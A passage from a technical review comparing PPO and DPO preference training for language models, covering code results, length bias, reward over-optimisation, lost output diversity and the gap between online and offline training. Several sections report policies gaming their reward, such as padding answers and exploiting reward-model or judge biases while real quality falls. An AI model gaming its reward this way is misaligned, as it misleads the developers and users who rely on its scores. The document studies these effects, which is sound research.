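The largest differences were on programming problems, where the researchers could score a program by running it. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the researchers paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. For iterative DPO, the model wrote the programs and the tests determined which were correct.

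On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. A filter removed those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and ten of the remaining programs were run on hidden tests. Code Llama 34B, an open Meta model for programming, solved 22.4% of the problems after PPO and 15.2% after SFT. After DPO it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments. The PPO model beat AlphaCode, a larger system built for such competitions, which solved 16.4%.

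On APPS, a broader set of programming problems, each model had five attempts per problem.

| Model and difficulty | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34B, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34B, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 13B, competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 7B, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 7B, competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

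PPO did slightly worse than SFT with the smallest model, possibly because a weak model rarely writes a program that passes all the tests, so PPO has few successes to learn from. A similar problem could arise in long writing if a model almost never produces a coherent story of the required length.

Xu and colleagues did not measure likelihood displacement, but it may explain why DPO failed so badly on code, because almost every alternative to a correct program is wrong. The preference pairs may also have contributed. When none of the model's own programs passed the tests, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen program. The chosen and rejected programs then differed in authorship as well as correctness, so DPO could reduce its loss by learning to recognise the dataset's coding style.

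DPO also depended more on the starting model than PPO did. When the researchers skipped SFT and trained Code Llama 13B directly, DPO's average score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%.

### Three changes that improved PPO

Xu and colleagues attributed PPO's earlier failures largely to its settings, and they tested three changes. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch:

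Âₜ ← (Âₜ − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch)

This keeps the size of the updates stable when rewards vary from batch to batch. The second change increased the batch size from 64 to 512 completions, which averages out more of the noise. The third lets the reference model slowly follow the policy:

θ_ref ← αθ_ref + (1 − α)θ

Here θ is the policy's parameters, θ_ref is the reference model's, and α is a constant slightly below 1. If α = 0.99, each update moves the reference model 1% of the way towards the policy.

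The table adds the changes one at a time. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS results are for the 34B model.

| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
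| With a larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Without these changes, PPO made the SFT model much worse at programming. The changes hardly mattered for dialogue, where even PPO without them scored well above DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678). They therefore explain PPO's success with code, but not its lead in dialogue. Later summaries such as *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) describe PPO as generally better than DPO but dependent on these techniques.

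The moving reference model could matter more for long text, where the KL penalty from a fixed reference can keep the policy close to its starting point. Moving the reference loosens that limit but also weakens the protection against over-optimisation. The programs in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long, too short to show how the two effects balance over a long story.

### The same data for both methods

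Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had already gone through SFT. They capped each of five preference datasets at 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the pairs and another with PPO, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The PPO model also learned from its own completions, but without additional labels.

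The table shows averages over six categories of benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, with a statistically significant average lead of 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods scored almost the same in factual knowledge and instruction following, although PPO led by 3.4 points on one instruction-following test, AlpacaEval 2, which is judged by a model.

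Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. With Chatbot Arena data, the safety score was 67.3 for DPO and 79.4 for PPO. Across the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points below DPO in safety. Much of the difference in the other averages comes from Nectar, where PPO scored 6.6 points higher than DPO in coding and 5.4 higher in reasoning, but 8.0 lower in truthfulness. PPO also made the models much more likely to write out their working, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

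The AlpacaEval 2 result is also weaker evidence of good writing than it seems. When Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes through the prompts, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its ability to follow checkable instructions peaked after half a pass and its accuracy in mathematics after one. They warn that a model can score well with a language-model judge while its other abilities decline.

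The choice of data affected results much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, whereas switching from DPO to PPO added at most 1.2 points. DPO with UltraFeedback beat PPO with any of the other four datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each answer separately on several qualities, and the answer with the higher average rating is preferred. Using that average instead of a single overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. Developers could do the same for long writing by including a separate rating for coherence.

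It made little difference which models wrote the answers in the preference pairs. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest models gave an average score of 57.3, and training on 10,000 from the weakest gave 57.5. Better prose in the pairs did not produce a better model, which supports the view that much of DPO's benefit comes from marking one completion as worse than another.

Later papers sometimes summarise these results loosely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) contrasts an 8% improvement from better data with 2.5% from PPO over DPO, but the first figure is for instruction following and truthfulness, and the second is PPO's largest gain in mathematics. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites the study among others as evidence that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality. But across the five shared datasets, the gap between the best and worst averages was 6.3 points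 for both methods, though the SafeRLHF results support the claim better.

PPO can also use a larger reward model without changing the policy's size. When the researchers used the reward model only to choose the best of 16 answers, replacing the 13-billion-parameter model with one of 70 billion raised the gain over the SFT model from 5.8 points to 10.3. In PPO training, however, the same change raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from mathematics. A reward model that recognises coherent stories more accurately might therefore improve the policy's writing less than expected.

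### Later comparisons

The Allen Institute repeated the comparison for its next model and found no advantage for PPO. In *Tulu 3* (2024), PPO scored slightly below a version of DPO that corrects for length, although the researchers thought more tuning might improve it. They used DPO for preference training and kept PPO mainly for tasks with answers that a program can check. The corrected loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the completion:

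L = −log σ((β/n_c) log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − (β/n_r) log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

where n_c and n_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected completions. This removes an obstacle to using DPO on long text. In the earlier example, a slight shift in style across two 5,000-token stories reduced the weight of a pair to 0.007. With the corrected loss and β at 5, the value in *Olmo 3* (2025), the weight is 0.49, the same as for two 50-token answers with the same shift. *Olmo 3*, from the same institute, applies this loss to sequences of up to 16,000 tokens.

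A recent comparison also found no clear winner. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, with both methods on two datasets. GPT-5.2 compared the answers with those of the SFT model, and both methods again did far better than SFT. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 84.3% of comparisons and PPO 80.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, PPO had a length-corrected win rate of 72.8% and DPO 68.7%.

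### Short answers and code as evidence about long text

These experiments used text shorter than about 1,000 words, the usual threshold for long writing. Xu and colleagues limited dialogue answers to 256 tokens, or about 200 words, and programs to 1,024 tokens. Ivison and colleagues set a limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, during PPO training. The two main comparisons in *Ultra-DPO* had the same limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

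None of the studies scored coherence directly. In the dialogue tests of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked to choose the "more helpful" answer, and its choice can also reflect a preference for length. PPO led DPO by 42 to 30 on these short answers, but that is almost no evidence about whether it would write a more coherent 5,000-word story.

The programming results are more relevant to coherence, because a program has to be consistent from beginning to end. If a variable is called "total" near the top and "sum" further down, the program may crash, just as a story becomes inconsistent when a dog named Rex becomes Max. Running the program also detects such mistakes without relying on a reader's taste. On this evidence, PPO is better than DPO at training a model to write text whose parts must agree.

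But test results don't measure a program's coherence, since a perfectly consistent program fails if it uses the wrong method and a repetitive one can pass. On CodeContests, a model also gets credit for a few good programs among 1,000, whereas someone who asks for a story usually reads only one version.

Competitive programming also has a different reward from story writing. PPO improved at programming with exact test results, but for a story it would have to rely on a reward model, which may miss contradictions and repetition. The coding results of Ivison and colleagues are closer to the story case, because their reward models learned from general preference pairs and did not run any code. In their tests, PPO's advantage in coding was 2.9 points, with gains on all five datasets, but without the dramatic failures that DPO had on CodeContests.

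## How length, over-optimisation and lost variety distort the comparison

A model can earn a higher reward or win more comparisons without becoming more coherent, by writing longer answers, exploiting mistakes in the reward model, or giving every prompt the same safe kind of story. PPO and DPO are both prone to these effects, but not equally, so the effects can change which method appears better.

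### How much of PPO's gain is length

Researchers noticed early that PPO makes answers longer, and most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain the extra length explained. They trained Llama 7B on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) and RLCD (dialogue with machine-made labels). They then grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the SFT and PPO models' rewards within each range, where length could hardly matter. This left 2% of PPO's reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

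The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the answer's length and L is the target length. If L is 156 tokens, any answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and any answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by language models. The last column shows a method that requires no training and picks the longest of eight SFT answers.

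| Data | PPO, reward model | PPO, length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

In these settings, a trained reward model was no more useful than a token count. But the judges did not simply reward length. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the model trained on the formula, but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

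### Length under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it lengthens answers too. Singhal and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same data. The table compares the average answer length, in tokens, of the SFT, PPO and DPO models.

| Data | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

PPO lengthened the answers more than DPO did on all three datasets, but in dialogue tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO's answers were six times as long as PPO's.

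DPO increases answer length by far more than the length bias in its data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used a dialogue dataset whose chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The DPO model's answers were about twice as long, and most of the growth came in the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

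This is partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in a certain style of prose by 0.02. At β = 0.1, a 100-token answer in that style has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 200-token answer has 0.4. If chosen answers are usually longer, making the style more probable lowers the loss on most pairs, whatever the answers contain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the same effect in terms of the gradient, and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation depends on length.

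This account is incomplete, because Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the dataset's own answers. But length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the DPO models wrote themselves. The bias therefore appears mainly in text unlike the training data, so checking the model on held-out pairs would not reveal it.

In a text of several thousand words, a push towards length counters early stopping, as when GPT-4o mini wrote only seven of the 100 sections requested. But the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to length, and a model with nothing to add can fill the extra space only by repeating itself or changing the subject.

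### Corrections to the loss and the win rate

Park and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that length explains part of each preference in advance. If r̂ is the implicit reward and n_c and n_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected completions, the loss is

L = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + α(n_c − n_r))

With α at 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. This adjustment raised win rates by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summaries, compared with standard DPO runs that produced answers of about the same length. For long writing, α would need retuning, because a pair whose chosen story is 1,000 tokens longer would start with a weight of 0.00005.

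*SimPO* (2024) divides each log-probability by the completion's length instead. It also drops the reference model and adds a margin γ by which the chosen completion must win:

L = −log σ((β/n_c) log π(chosen | x) − (β/n_r) log π(rejected | x) − γ)

In the paper's experiments, removing the division did more damage than removing any other part of the method. Without it, the model ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen answer was shorter. *Tulu 3* applies the same division to the log-ratios in its length-corrected DPO loss.

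Dividing the log-probability by length makes the loss fairer to short answers but less sensitive to local errors in long text, such as a single contradiction. If training lowers the log-probability of a wrong name by 5, the average per token falls by 0.1 in an answer of 50 tokens, but by only 0.001 in a story of 5,000 tokens.

Judges can favour length as well, so win rates also need correcting. Most of the length-corrected figures for PPO and DPO use the method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Removing the length term from the prediction gives the corrected win rate. For example, if the model contributes 0.4 and its extra length 0.6, the win rate falls from σ(1.0), or 73%, to σ(0.4), or 60%. The correction raised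 AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

### When longer answers are fuller answers

Someone who asks for a 3,000-word history of a town has good reason to prefer a 3,000-word answer to a 900-word one. A correction that removes all credit for length would treat that preference as a bias.

Corrections to reward models have already caused this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which two common corrections weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be lengthened or shortened without becoming wrong. An older model rewarded wordiness,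 but some of the best current ones penalised it. PPO with a reward model that penalises wordiness could teach a policy to end its stories early.

Singhal and colleagues show that the right correction for length depends on the data. They trained new reward models on preferences in which the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, PPO with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO, and won 57% of comparisons between the two. On WebGPT, the new reward model predicted preferences correctly only 53% of the time, close to chance, so length had accounted for most of what the original model had learned.

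Surface features other than length can also raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among them. In a long report, frequent breaks and bold phrases can make the argument look more structured than it is.

### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Length bias is a special case of over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the general effect by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used PPO to optimise a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

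The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20. By a divergence of 148 it is back at zero, no better than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reducing b to 0.3 in the example moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and raises it to 3.1.

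Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty protected against over-optimisation less than expected. It acted much like early stopping, slowing the policy down without raising the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

These curves come from answers to general instructions, not from long stories. Because KL divergence adds up over tokens, a long story reaches any given divergence with much less change per token. It is unknown whether the peak for long text comes at a proportionally larger divergence. Faults that the reward model misses may matter more than the exact position of the peak. In 2020, OpenAI's larger summarisation reward model barely beat chance at rejecting a title repeated twice, and PPO does little to discourage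 a fault that its reward model doesn't penalise.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can show the same rise and fall, even though it never optimises against a learned score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of β for each. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose, peaked and declined, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the curve well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

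The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately and relied more on length than the larger ones did. Park and colleagues' length correction did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

Rafailov and colleagues say this happens because preference pairs do not fully determine the policy, the same weakness that Xu and colleagues had shown with three completions. Disagreement between annotators is enough to cause it. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards, even if almost all the probability has moved to a third completion.

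DPO's training metrics also give developers little warning of over-optimisation. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly predicted its win rate, so developers must generate and judge new text to find the best checkpoint. PPO's learned reward can be misleading too, but developers can check it by using a second reward model to score the completions that PPO already generates during training.

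*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over-optimised DPO models write overly long answers with meaningless repetitions, and attributes this to neurons whose weights have become too similar. This suggests that training with DPO for too long can make text less coherent, which is one of the problems preference training is meant to fix.

It is harder to say which method over-optimises more. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a finding that online versions of DPO-type methods achieve better results than offline ones at the same KL divergence, although both eventually decline. This suggests that training on freshly generated text helps, which would favour PPO over ordinary DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the decline as established in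 both families.

In the newest comparison, the *Ultra-DPO* experiments of November 2026, He and colleagues found mixed results when they tested offline DPO against GRPO-based RLHF on the HH-RLHF conversations. The win rate rose with the learned reward throughout the tested range of RLHF training, but DPO had the higher win rate at small KL divergences. They attribute the trade-off to what each method learns from. DPO uses the annotators' real labels, but only on a fixed set of answers, and it can fail on the different answers that the policy later writes.

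Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different algorithms have optimised, because a policy can move far from its starting point without affecting reward or quality, or change its behaviour greatly with a small, well-aimed shift. DPO's early lead at equal KL divergence shows that it gained more per unit of divergence, but does not establish that it is less prone to over-optimisation.

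### Variety and the writing of stories

A win rate compares answers one pair at a time, so it does not show whether a model writes nearly the same story every time. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from models trained with SFT and with PPO. The PPO model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, and a stronger KL penalty reduced variety further. The researchers found no clear loss of variety in longer answers to instructions, but they suspected that their measures worked only on short text. PPO's performance fell less than SFT's on instructions with several dependent steps, which differed most from the training data.

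More recent measurements suggest that SFT causes much of the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 7B models through three stages of training. The Think models learned from step-by-step reasoning and the Instruct models from broader data. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the untuned base model's variety.

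| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed more variety than reinforcement learning in both cases, but this does not test DPO against PPO. The reinforcement learning stage came last, used a method related to GRPO with checkable rewards, and started from models that had already lost most of their variety. DPO's effect also depended on how much variety remained after SFT.

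Story writing showed the sharpest conflict between variety and quality. By a measure of effective variety, sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 after full training. Yet the trained models' stories won over 97% of comparisons with the base model's. Their vocabulary became more varied, but the stories became more alike in meaning, so counting distinct word sequences would have missed the loss of variety.

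Some lost variety is no loss at all. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that part of the decline came from the disappearance of wrong answers. Incoherent stories may have disappeared in the same way. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built this idea into their measure. For two stories with quality scores V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the useful difference is

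V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

On a measure that combines quality and variety, two good stories with quality 0.8 each and similarity 0.5 score 0.32, while two poor but less similar stories with quality 0.4 each and similarity 0.2 score 0.13. By this measure, models trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO produced more useful variety than SFT and base models, in both programs and creative writing. With quality left out of the measure, the preference-trained models often had less variety, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore depends on how heavily quality counts. For stories, a single language model judged both quality and similarity.

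*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for long text. They cut human stories of up to 5,000 words at four points, the earliest 40% of the way through, and had Olmo 32B models from each stage of training write the endings. For each ending, they measured how unevenly the topic moved from sentence to sentence. Human writers tend to dwell on a subject and then shift abruptly. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's endings were 8% less uneven than the human ones, the SFT model's 15%, and the final model's 22%. Conflict and surprise also became rarer, and the endings grew more alike in style, regardless of where the story came from.

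Li and colleagues describe the final models' fiction as coherent and readable but flat. Their measures don't count contradictions, so they can't show whether steadier movement makes a plot more consistent. A judge could mistake steadiness for consistency, because a story that never changes pace gives few signs of incoherence. The models were trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, and none was trained with PPO and a preference reward model, so the experiment does not show that DPO flattens stories more than PPO would.

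Developers can counter the loss of variety by changing the preference data or the loss function. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects preference pairs that favour good but unusual answers, which increased variety in creative tasks without lowering quality. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds terms to the DPO loss for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. In a long story, rewarding surprise could make the text less coherent if the model learns to add plot turns that nothing earlier in the story supports.

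## Explanations of the gap between DPO and online training, 2024 to 2026

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in its loss function, its use of fresh samples and its separate reward model, and most comparisons change all three at once. From 2024, researchers varied them separately, mainly by running DPO or a similar method online. If DPO matches PPO once it trains on fresh samples, the loss function did not cause the gap.

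### The same loss with different samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran one of the first controlled tests. They used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO:

L = (log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] − m)²

The constant m is a target for the gap between the two log-ratios. In the offline version, the pairs came from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the policy wrote both completions, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one. A larger "gold" model stood in for human annotators, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation.

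Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, which covered summaries and several kinds of dialogue. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The researchers tried more settings for the offline runs than for the online ones, so poor tuning of the offline method does not explain the gap.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of text. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on those pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in shuffled order gave little improvement over the fixed dataset, except on Chatbot Arena conversations. Light shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems to help most when the policy trains on it while still writing similar text.

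Training on pairs of better-written responses did not close the gap either. When the fully trained online policy generated all the pairs, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs from a model close to the SFT model worked better, probably because they resembled the policy's own outputs at the start of training.

Offline training also made models better at ranking text than at writing it. When policies ranked pairs of completions by implicit reward, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly, yet wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, more accurate ranking was not associated with a higher win rate. The gap between offline and online training also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast two completions.

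*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh samples are more valuable when the SFT model rarely writes the best completions, because the policy then has to move a long way and older samples soon stop resembling its output. When the SFT model already writes the best completions often, older samples work almost as well.

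They showed this with artificial rewards for length. In one task, the shortest answers received the highest reward, and the SFT model seldom wrote them. PPO learned faster when it sampled small batches often than when it trained on large batches that became outdated as the policy changed. In another task, answers of average length received the highest reward, and batch size hardly mattered. Fresh samples helped even more when the shortest answers received the highest reward and the preference data consisted mainly of answers unlike the SFT model's.

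The negative gradient, the part of an update that makes bad completions less likely, also helped, and its benefits complemented those of fresh sampling. PPO has both, DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT has neither.

Coherent long text probably resembles the task with very short answers, because SFT models rarely produce it. In the earlier example, only 5% of 3,000-token texts were free of slips. Fresh samples should therefore matter more for long stories than for short answers, although Tajwar and colleagues did not test this.

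### How fresh the samples must be

Online DPO does not have to refresh its samples at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a sampling model wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. The training runs differed only in how often the sampling model received the policy's latest parameters. In offline DPO it never received them, so the original model wrote every answer.

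They also tested a simplified form of GRPO with the same reward model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and scores on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 |
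| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 54.3 |

With the same reward model, training on fresh samples raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points. Switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered that win rate by 8 points but raised the Arena-Hard score by 4. The source of the training text therefore mattered much more than the choice between these two algorithms. The experiment did not include PPO with a value network.

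Refreshing every five or ten steps gave most of the benefit. Refreshing every 100 steps made training on these conversations unstable but worked well for mathematics, where accuracy on a standard test was 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. A program checked the final mathematics answers, so the reward could not diverge from correctness.

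The reward for conversations was less reliable. Answers grew longer during online training, and Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards longer answers. Online DPO on conversations alone also reduced accuracy on the mathematics test from 47.4% to 35.0%. Ivison and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off with PPO.

However, a model's own text is not always the best training material. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models, either on answers from an existing dataset or on answers the model itself had generated. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

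| Model | Before DPO | Existing answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama improved three times as much when trained on its own answers as on existing ones, while Zephyr improved more than twice as much on existing answers. After that first round on existing answers, Zephyr also gained more from its own, reaching 33.3% after a second round on them, compared with 23.8% after a second round on existing answers.

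Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and then needs high-quality examples close to its own best writing. A model that cannot yet write a coherent long story might therefore need other models' stories before it can learn from its own. If 5% of its stories are coherent, a batch of four contains at least one coherent story 19% of the time. If only 0.1% are coherent, the chance falls to 0.4%, and almost all comparisons are between two incoherent stories.

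### A proof that the gap should not exist

Online training adds no new human judgements, because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO and its scores for new completions are only predictions based on those pairs. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about its source, so training a reward model can only preserve or lose information about people's preferences.

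*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-stage RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under two assumptions. Every policy defines an implicit reward, and the first assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies can. The second is that both stages, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, find the best solution. The reward model then learns the function that best fits the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning finds the policy whose implicit reward is that function. DPO finds the same policy directly, because it searches the same functions for the best fit to the same pairs.

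In practice, online training still performed better. The experiments used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. The loss and settings stayed the same, so only the training data changed.

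GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries. Online DPO stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO when the researchers used fewer human preference pairs. It also improved models that had already gone through offline DPO, without new human labels.

### Six explanations and their tests

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap. The simplest is that feedback on a model's own samples is inherently more useful, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how predicted labels could help. They also question whether online training helps by teaching models to recover from their mistakes, as DAgger teaches a kart-driving model to do, because a language model cannot delete a wrong token. That objection is weaker for prose, where a later sentence can explain an apparent contradiction.

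DPO might instead fail to keep the policy near the reference model, as Xu and colleagues' counterexample suggests. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they used the same form of regularisation in their online and offline runs, and earlier research had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

A third possibility is that extra samples make it easier to find a good policy even if they contain no new information, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier to solve. In a test of this explanation, adding prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

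Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the original pairs with pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, but it only matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT model. Both methods were then training on text from the same model, so a reward model's labels alone gave no advantage. The improvement came only with samples from a better policy, which suggests that training on newly generated text matters.

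The fifth explanation is that ordinary reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text than the implicit rewards from policies. Swamy and colleagues compared the two at the same model size and found that the ordinary reward model predicted unseen preferences more accurately and was better at picking the best of many new summaries. This confirmed the difference but did not explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

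Their own explanation is that judging a text is easier to learn than writing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. If the reward model learns a simple rule from the preference pairs, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs for complicated reasons.

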